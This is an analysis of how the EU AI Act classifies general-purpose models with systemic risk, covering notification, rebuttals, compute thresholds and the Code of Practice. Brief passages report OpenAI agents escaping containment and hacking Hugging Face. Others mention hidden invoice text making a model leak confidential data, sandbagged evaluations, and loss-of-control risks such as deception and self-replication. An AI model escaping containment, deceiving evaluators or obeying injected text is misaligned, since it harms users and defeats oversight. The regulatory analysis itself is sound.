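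The narrow and compromise readings are arguments from the text, and no named commentator is known to defend either. The Commission does not appear to have taken a public position, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. The compromise reading seems the most defensible of the three. If the Commission designated a model on user numbers alone, the provider would have a good argument for annulling the decision, so a careful decision would also include findings about capabilities.

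### A small model with thousands of business customers

Suppose a company builds a model with 8 billion parameters by distilling a parent model with 100 billion. The parent generates 2 trillion tokens of private text, which takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The company trains the small model on this text and 8 trillion other tokens, which takes another 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9% of the threshold for systemic risk. The model is still likely to count as general-purpose, because it produces text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

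The company sells access through an API to 14,000 registered businesses in the EU. Many are software firms that have built the model into programs for accounting, recruitment and customer service.

| Criterion | Facts | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 8 billion | Weakens it |
| (b) Data | 10 trillion tokens, of which a stronger model wrote 2 trillion | Mixed: moderate size, possibly high quality |
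| (c) Compute | 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Weakens it |
| (d) Modalities | Text only | Little effect |
| (e) Benchmarks and autonomy | Similar to the best models of 18 months earlier; can use tools and carry out short tasks alone | Mixed: capable, but behind the frontier |
| (f) Market reach | 14,000 registered business users in the EU | Strengthens it: the presumption applies |
| (g) Registered end-users | 400,000 with the provider; perhaps 30 million people use its customers' products | Strengthens it somewhat, though the registered number is modest |

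The company is well past the 10,000 mark, but it does not have to notify the Commission and has no systemic-risk duties. If the Commission considered designating the model, its decision would depend mainly on criterion (e) and on how it read Article 51(1)(b).

Under the broad reading, the Commission could argue that a single flaw would affect thousands of firms at once. An attacker might discover that hidden text in an invoice makes the model reveal confidential data, then use the same trick against every accounting program that contains the model. Under the narrow reading, the Commission could not designate the model, because its capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The compromise reading would probably lead to the same result, since 18 months is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

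If tests showed that the small model had kept nearly all the abilities of a frontier parent model, it would have high-impact capabilities despite its low training compute. All three readings would then allow designation, and the provider would have to notify the Commission under Article 52(1) without waiting for a decision.

If the company had 9,000 business users, fewer than the 10,000 needed for the presumption, the Commission could still find that the model had a high impact on the market if it had other evidence. The same would be true if the company released the weights and 14,000 firms downloaded them without registering.

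### Designations and alerts so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model or received a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's 23 November meeting, mentions neither. It does report that panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment.

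The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In late November the Commission was still gathering information about incidents from AI companies, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

The panel could have sent an alert without the public knowing, since Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it. A designation should become public through the list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission does not appear to have published that list yet.

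The panel has also had little time to use its power to issue alerts. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but the rules on alerts began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page. The panel's early work covers model evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many of these concerns are greatest for the most capable models, which usually exceed 10^25 FLOP and so enter the systemic-risk class without a designation.

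## Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

A provider must notify the Commission if its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) requires the notification "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider can use the same notification to argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk, but the systemic-risk duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

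### When the two weeks start

The two-week notification period can start before the model is trained. According to recital 112, companies allocate compute for large training runs in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. The European Commission expects them to estimate training compute before pre-training, and if that estimate is above the threshold, the period starts then.

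Under the guidelines, the duty to notify arises once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. An approved compute budget would almost certainly satisfy this test, while a vague option to extend a run later probably would not. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify whose knowledge within a company counts. A careful provider would count the notification period from the day it commits the compute, and tell its lawyers about the estimate that day.

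According to recital 112, early notice helps the AI Office anticipate new systemic-risk models and lets providers start working with the Office before release.

A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold should keep tracking its actual and expected compute, because a decision to train further can start the two-week notification period. For example, if a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and three months later approves another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the period starts on approval, because the company then knows that the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25.

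According to the European Commission's FAQ, the notification duty covers systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a model purely for research, or for sale elsewhere, therefore does not seem to have to notify the Commission until it plans an EU release.

As worded, Article 52(1) applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it. In its guidelines, however, the European Commission recognises only two triggers for notification: passing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a model that has high-impact capabilities using enough compute to pass the one-third test. If a company used distillation to produce a frontier-level model with only 10^24 FLOP, it would have to notify under the Act's wording but not under the guidelines. The model would be in the systemic-risk class either way, so notifying would be safer.

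### What the notification contains

Article 52(1) asks for the information necessary to show that the model has met the requirement. Under the guidelines, this should cover in particular:

- the provider's estimate of the compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25);
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information.

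Providers must send notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging documents, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Confidentiality matters because a notification can reveal a company's plans before it has announced a model. The page also links to an explanation of the template.

An authorised representative can submit the documents for a provider based outside the EU, but the notification may be due before the provider has to appoint one.

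### Arguing that the model does not belong in the class

Under Article 52(2), a provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider must submit these arguments with its notification, so it has at most two weeks to prepare them unless it started earlier.

The provider bears the burden of producing evidence. If it disputes that its model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will assess whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt is unlikely to be enough.

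The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, has a very similar procedure for contesting classification. In September 2023 the Commission accepted companies' arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, but rejected ByteDance's for TikTok.

The most promising argument against the classification is that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. If that is so, the model by definition has no systemic risks. The European Commission says providers should submit whatever they know about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If training has not started, they can submit forecasts based on scaling analyses, in which a developer trains several smaller models, measures how their scores improve with compute, and extrapolates to the full-size model.

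The Commission also strongly advises providers to include other information that bears on capabilities:

- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output;
- the expected use of tools and the expected context length.

A model that can search the web or run code may accomplish much more than its scores without tools suggest. A provider that left tool use out of its forecast would give the Commission an easy reason to doubt it.

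#### A moving standard

The standard that a provider's model is compared with rises as the best models improve. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a weak case against classification when the best models used little more than that. Its case is better now that some models have used far more (about 38 times as much for Grok-3, on Epoch AI's estimate).

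Under the guidelines, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models "at the time of notification". If a provider notifies in January and releases the model in October, the Commission would compare it with the best models available in January, so the provider could not rely on more advanced models that competitors released in the meantime.

The Act is also unclear about how a model stops being classified as having systemic risk once more advanced models have overtaken it. An earlier European Commission Q&A links systemic risks to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact, which suggests that older models should lose the classification. But a provider has to present its Article 52(2) arguments against classification with the notification, and it can request reassessment only if the Commission has designated the model under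 Article 52(4). The provider of an older model above 10^25 FLOP could ask the Commission to reconsider, but the Act provides no procedure for this.

#### Why safeguards do not count

A provider might instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission allows this argument in principle, but does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for it. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate those risks under Article 55.

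This makes practical sense because, if safeguards could take a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have any duty under Article 55 to maintain or test them. Users may find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove them with further training.

The line between a safeguard and a characteristic of the model is less clear when a provider removes dangerous material from the training data. Filtering out most of virology, for example, is a safeguard, but it also limits the model's capabilities in virology, and the guidelines list data selection among the relevant evidence. The provider could reasonably argue that the model lacks a particular dangerous capability, but that would probably not be enough if the model still matched the best models in programming, cyberattacks and other areas.

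The guidelines give no example of a model that has high-impact capabilities but no systemic risk, and it is hard to think of a convincing one.

### How the Commission decides, and the effects

Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must send a draft decision and let the provider respond. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets, and the final decision must give reasons. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

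*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed procedural rules for model evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but not for disputes over classification. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. No equivalent minimum applies to answering a draft rejection, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

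A slow decision mainly hurts the provider, because contesting the classification does not suspend its duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which for most models is when it passed the compute threshold. A provider that did nothing while it waited would have been in breach the whole time. It could challenge the rejection before the EU's General Court within two months, but under the EU treaties a court challenge does not automatically suspend a decision.

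If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have been based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the criteria in Annex XIII.

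If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1) and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, which is not the case when the Commission designates a model on Annex XIII grounds.

### An example from compute plan to decision

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and later stages another 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The figures and dates in this example are invented, and the Commission could take much more or less time than it does here.

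| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The company approves the compute budget, and the two weeks start |
| 21 January | It notifies the Commission through EU SEND and attaches its arguments |
| 25 January | The deadline for notification expires |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts, using about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day |
| 8 April | The total passes 10^25 FLOP, and the systemic-risk duties begin |
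| 3 May | If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision |
| 14 June | The Commission informs the company of its decision |

In a strong rebuttal, the company would submit results from five smaller models with the same architecture and use them to forecast the new model's scores. It would forecast 30% to 38% on a difficult test of long programming tasks, on which the best models available in January score about 80%, and similar gaps in reasoning, cyberattacks and biology. The same method would already have predicted the scores of the company's previous model to within two percentage points. The company would also account for the tools the model will use, describe its training data, and offer to send the actual results once training ends.

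This evidence is relevant because it concerns how the model compares with the best ones. The Commission might still object that later stages of training could improve the model more than the forecast assumes, since scaling analyses of pre-training may be a poor guide to the effects of reinforcement learning. The company could strengthen its case by showing how much those stages had improved the smaller models.

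In a weak rebuttal, the company would argue that the model will refuse to help with weapons, that the company will store the weights securely, and that the total exceeds the threshold by only 20%. It would also forecast a score of 91% on an old general-knowledge test. Refusals and secure storage are safeguards, so they do not count. The small margin is relevant but proves little by itself. If the best models also score a little over 90% on the old test, the forecast supports the presumption.

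If the Commission accepts the strong rebuttal on 14 June, the company's systemic-risk duties end that day, but it has had to comply with them since 8 April. If it rejects the weak one, the duties continue. A company that waited for the decision before starting any of the work would have been in breach for 67 days.

The model could re-enter the class even after the Commission has accepted the company's rebuttal. Suppose the company adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in November, and the model's score on the programming test rises to 75%. The company would have to notify the Commission again, because the large capability gap that led the Commission to accept the rebuttal has nearly closed.

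### Known notifications and the public list

As of early December 2026, no provider is publicly known to have notified the Commission of a particular model or contested its classification. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but sets no deadline for the first version, and the Commission does not appear to have published one yet. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the duties for the most advanced models but does not name any of them or mention a list.

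The AI Office seems to know which providers it regards as having models with systemic risk. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the Office asked these providers additional questions about their Article 55 duties in its August requests for information. It could have identified them through notifications, informal contacts or its own estimates.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. In March, an official said that large providers had been reluctant to share information with the AI Office, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official was talking about compliance in general, so the remark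 is not evidence that any provider failed to notify the Commission.

Some disagreements about classification may never lead to a formal decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogue with providers and uses formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

Without the list, a company that builds on someone else's model has no official way to check whether the model is classified as having systemic risk, and has to rely on the provider's own statements or outside estimates of compute. Even a published list might be incomplete, because the Commission could use the exception for confidential information to leave out a model that its provider had notified but not yet announced. Article 52 also does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals, so outsiders might not be able to tell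 whether a well-known model above 10^25 FLOP was missing because its provider had won an exemption.

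## Judging whether the triggers catch the right models

The Commission has not publicly designated any model, so in practice whether a provider has the stricter duties depends on training compute. Compute is only a proxy for capability, so whether it identifies the right models depends partly on evidence of how closely the two are related. It also depends on the purpose of the class, since a rule meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger needs a different threshold from one meant to catch the most capable models at any given time.

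### The case for compute

A provider knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and user numbers only after release, when it may be too late to stop the weights from spreading. Compute is also a guide to a model's capabilities and risks, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The evidence comes from scaling laws, the consistent patterns in how models get better at predicting text as developers use more compute.

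In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call compute the best proxy available before deployment. Heim is an author of both works, and the study does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies could help verify compute without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a threshold also directs the rules at the developers with the most resources.

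Those costs also make a large training run hard to hide. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips running for 58 days. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. Few university groups could reach the threshold by accident, and a company that reached it would leave traces with its staff and its cloud or electricity supplier. A company could still conceal a run, so Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters.

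Non-profit policy groups have mostly defended compute thresholds for a limited purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using the threshold to filter models and trigger further scrutiny. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in its summary of Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, advises regulators not to use compute alone to decide what protections a model needs.

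The Act goes somewhat further than this advice. A provider that passes 10^25 FLOP takes on all four additional duties at once, and must make the case against the presumption if it thinks it is wrong. But the duties are somewhat proportionate, since a provider whose evaluations find little risk has less to mitigate.

### How models gain capability with less training compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. To measure how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

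score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

With this scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, a figure that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also cites. Older work found slower progress. In a 2024 study of 231 language models, described in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

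The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^25 FLOP.

| Time since the original model | At 2.7-fold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 5.1 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The EU's negotiators reached agreement on the Act in December 2023, so the last row describes roughly the present. At the sixfold rate, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 using less than 10^23 FLOP, the guidelines' indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. An extrapolation this long is unreliable, because techniques that help large models may do less for small ones.

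These estimates show that 10^25 FLOP does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. However, a model trained a year later with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP does not necessarily belong in the systemic-risk class, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and those have improved too. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

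Those two models also show that ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This matters less for a threshold than for a ranking, since both models probably took well over 10^25 FLOP to train.

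The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Reinforcement learning may explain part of this, because the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, but the timing alone does not prove the cause. Reinforcement learning counts towards a model's total training compute, but if it adds more capability per operation than pre-training does, two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability.

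A provider that owns a frontier model can distill it into a smaller one that keeps many of its abilities, without counting the compute used to train the original.

The EU's compute threshold does not count computation at the time of use either, and nor do the others compared in *Beyond Training* (2026). Yet a model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and chooses the best. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut compute in use about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more in training. If the trade-off also works in reverse, at a one-to-one ratio, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 by using ten times as much compute per answer. A customer might use that extra compute long after release, without the provider's knowledge.

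A developer could also use such techniques on purpose to avoid the stricter duties, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns.

### What Anthropic's disclosure adds

Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The best models are therefore not necessarily the ones trained with the most compute, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude some of them.

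The disclosure does not show that 10^25 is too high. Anthropic wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but a model could use five times less and still be at twice the EU threshold. The disclosure also says "most", not all, and LessWrong commenter Vladimir_Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

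Anthropic says public estimates of its compute have typically been too high, which weakens one argument for the threshold, that outsiders can check it. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models and now thinks some of them took less than 10^26. The revision shows how unreliable estimates based on prices and chip supplies can be. This may matter little to a regulator that can demand training logs, and outsiders may not have overestimated other companies' models.

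### Harmless models caught and dangerous ones missed

The threshold catches Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, plausibly without much benefit. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) estimates from the model's 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens that training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. When Meta released it in July 2024, it was among the best open-weight models, but anyone can now download much better ones. Nobody has shown that it is harmless, but evaluating it today would probably reveal few risks that newer models do not also present.

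Models that the triggers miss are harder to find, because developers below the threshold have less reason to publish evidence of danger. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good candidate. DeepSeek trained its base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the later reinforcement learning probably added only a small fraction. By DeepSeek's own results, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights, so no one could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

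R1 could have qualified under Article 51(1)(a) despite its low compute, but only if someone had evaluated it and concluded that it matched the most advanced models.

A model can also be dangerous in one field while being unremarkable in most others. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, partly because of its unusual types of input and output. The obvious objection is that a protein model lacks the generality the Act requires. If so, no change to the compute threshold would bring it under the systemic-risk rules.

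Classifying a harmless model as having systemic risk wastes its provider's money and the AI Office's time, while a dangerous model that is not classified this way might reach the public without the evaluations and security that the Act requires. That risk is a reason to accept some unnecessary classifications, but not too many, because an overloaded AI Office would scrutinise the dangerous models less carefully.

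### Raising or lowering the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators. "Shall" suggests a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three months.

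As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3) or opened a consultation on one, though it says the threshold is under review. Article 51(3) mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change. Better algorithms favour a lower threshold because they let developers build a given model with less compute, while more efficient hardware favours a higher one because it makes large training runs cheaper and more common.

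The argument for raising the compute threshold is that the class should contain only frontier models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly. They think a fixed level of capability gets harder to track as algorithms improve. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, and Epoch AI listed 33 by about the middle of that year, so the class is probably already larger than Erben and colleagues recommend.

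A tenfold increase might not achieve it either, because Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. A higher threshold would spare models like Llama 3.1, but it would also remove the presumption for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

*The Closing Window* argues the opposite, that the threshold must fall if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. The paper covers how governments could restrain advanced AI in general, and it acknowledges that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if training became efficient enough, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train such a model.

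Lowering the EU threshold would catch more models like DeepSeek-R1, but also many that present no unusual risk, including some from smaller companies. A very low threshold might also be unlawful, because the delegated act must reflect the state of the art and the class covers models whose capabilities match those of the best models.

The two approaches give thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If the threshold is meant to keep catching models that can do what a 10^25 FLOP model could do in December 2023, it should now be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, using the slower efficiency rate of 2.7-fold a year. If it is meant to keep pace with the largest training runs, whose compute has grown about fourfold a year according to *From AGI to ASI*, it should be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Better measurement will not reconcile these figures, because the disagreement is about which models the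 law should cover.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours the frontier approach. But many of the dangers in recital 110 do not depend on how a model compares with others. For example, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one.

### Benchmarks, developers and designation

Adding capability benchmarks would address the weakness of compute as a trigger more directly than changing the compute threshold, and Article 51(3) already allows it. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, equivalent to roughly four months of progress. A rule that covered every model within 0.2 units of the best would have caught about ten, however much compute each had used. Older models would drop out as the best models improved.

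Such a scale reduces each model to one number, which can hide the particular skills its developer focused on. For example, Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and some did worse on a test that involves images. A model with exceptional skill in biology could have an ordinary overall score. Providers might also fail to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, by accident or because a low score keeps the model out of the systemic-risk class.

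Model providers also have reservations. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports using compute "for now" as an imperfect but practical measure that companies already have to track. It also asks for a capability-based alternative, but argues that benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to give legal certainty on their own.

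Legal certainty is a reasonable concern, particularly when fines are possible. But an alternative that providers could choose only when it helped them would remove models from the class without adding any that had been missed. To correct both errors, benchmark results would have to be able to bring models into the class as well as take them out.

Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that the Act already leaves too much to companies. *Beyond Training* cites Carey's argument that making systemic risk the trigger "institutionalises uncertainty" and delegates important decisions about risk to private actors. The compute threshold is the part of Article 51 least open to this criticism, since the number is public and the same for everyone. Replacing it entirely with a judgement about capabilities would increase the uncertainty.

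OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure in November 2026, though not for the EU rules. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training stages. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but warned that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. As a legal trigger, pretraining loss would therefore share one of the main weaknesses of a pre-training compute count.

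A different approach would classify developers instead of models, as California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, partly does. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covering the whole company makes it harder for a developer to escape duties by splitting work among several models or releasing a distilled version. This approach could also cover models that a company uses only internally.

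But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A small company with a very capable model might escape the duties, while a large one would have them even for its modest models. Covering the right company is also not enough if the duties are too narrow. When OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, California considered the event to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because Article 51 classifies models, the EU could not adopt a developer-based test by delegated act, and the legislators would have to amend the Act.

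The Commission could instead designate more models. It can already consider the whole model, including its autonomy and access to tools, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* considers a better basis for regulation than compute. Designation suits unusual cases, such as a distilled model with frontier capabilities. But each decision takes staff and evidence, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questions how the AI Office would divide its scarce resources among all the general-purpose models it might have to evaluate. The Commission has not publicly designated a model in more than a year, so this route is hard to rely on for finding many missed models.

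The most workable approach is probably to keep a compute threshold for early notification and add a capability test that can bring models into the systemic-risk category or remove them from it. The Commission already has some groundwork for such a test. The Joint Research Centre's six studies include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, and *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines safety tests. Bringing models in is easier than removing them, because a benchmark added by delegated act could support a finding of high-impact capabilities, whereas a formal way out for older models might require the legislators to amend Article 52.

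### What reach adds

Measuring a model's reach can reveal harms that neither compute nor capability tests would detect. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, uses bias as an example of a risk that becomes systemic when many people use a model. A slight bias that affects few people in a little-used model could affect millions in one that screens job applications across Europe. The study proposes a way to measure and report reach so that regulators can identify such models, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

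However, the number of users measures only exposure, and harm also depends on how often the model fails and how serious each failure is. A transcription model with 20 million users may do almost no damage, while a model with 2,000 users could contribute to a disaster if one of them used it to make a pathogen.

Reach does capture more than exposure when many organisations depend on the same model, because their errors then coincide. Suppose a suitable candidate applies to five employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of suitable people. If the five programs err independently, the chance that all of them reject the candidate is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they all fall on the same people. A security flaw in a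 shared model can likewise affect every organisation that uses it.

The Act's presumption of 10,000 registered business users detects this kind of dependence only roughly. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about 0.03% of them, and a company that drafts the odd email with the model counts the same as one that uses it to handle every insurance claim. The number and type of decisions a model influences, its share of a particular sector, and how quickly its customers could switch to another model would be better indicators of possible harm. Providers may not have all this information, since their customers often build the final product.

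It is also uncertain how far the Commission could act on such data. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are essential to systemic risk, and that a model must also meet the rest of the Act's definition to be classified as having systemic risk. This is close to the narrow reading of Article 51(1)(b), under which the Commission could not designate a widely used model with modest capabilities. In an older Q&A, however, the Commission accepts that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and extends what it can do.

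If the narrow reading is right, the Act deals with a biased recruitment model mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, which bind the firms that make and use the recruitment software. If the bias comes from the underlying model, these firms can test for it and work around it, but often only the model's provider can correct it for everyone at once.

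## Assessing systemic risks and deciding whether to release

The Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves the method open. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out a procedure for signatories to complete before they place a model on the market. In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

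The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The commitments below apply only to signatories.

### The Framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The Framework contains:

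- a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates risks;
- the points at which it runs quicker, "lighter-touch" evaluations, for example after a certain amount of training compute or before it gives more users access;
- its risk tiers or other criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with its reasons for choosing them;
- the safety and security measures it would need at each tier;
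- an estimate of when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, and how the company updates the Framework.

The company must confirm the Framework, which means obtaining the internal approvals it needs, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. A company that notifies the Commission on 21 January 2027 and plans an October release has until 18 February. If it notified the Commission only three weeks before release, it would have one week.

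Because providers often have to notify before training starts, the Framework will usually be due when they can only forecast the model's capabilities. They then have five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text.

The Code also describes a division of responsibility that it presumes to be adequate. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks from those activities. Another executive, who is not responsible for research or products, supports and monitors this work, and internal auditors check it. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

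Companies can start from a public-domain template published by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The template draws mainly on the Code and contains example wording and placeholders, but METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

### Identifying the risks

The company must complete at least one full assessment before it places the model on the market, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It begins by identifying the risks. Every signatory has to include four "specified" systemic risks:

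- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for someone to design, obtain or use such a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model that creates or improves other AI models by itself.
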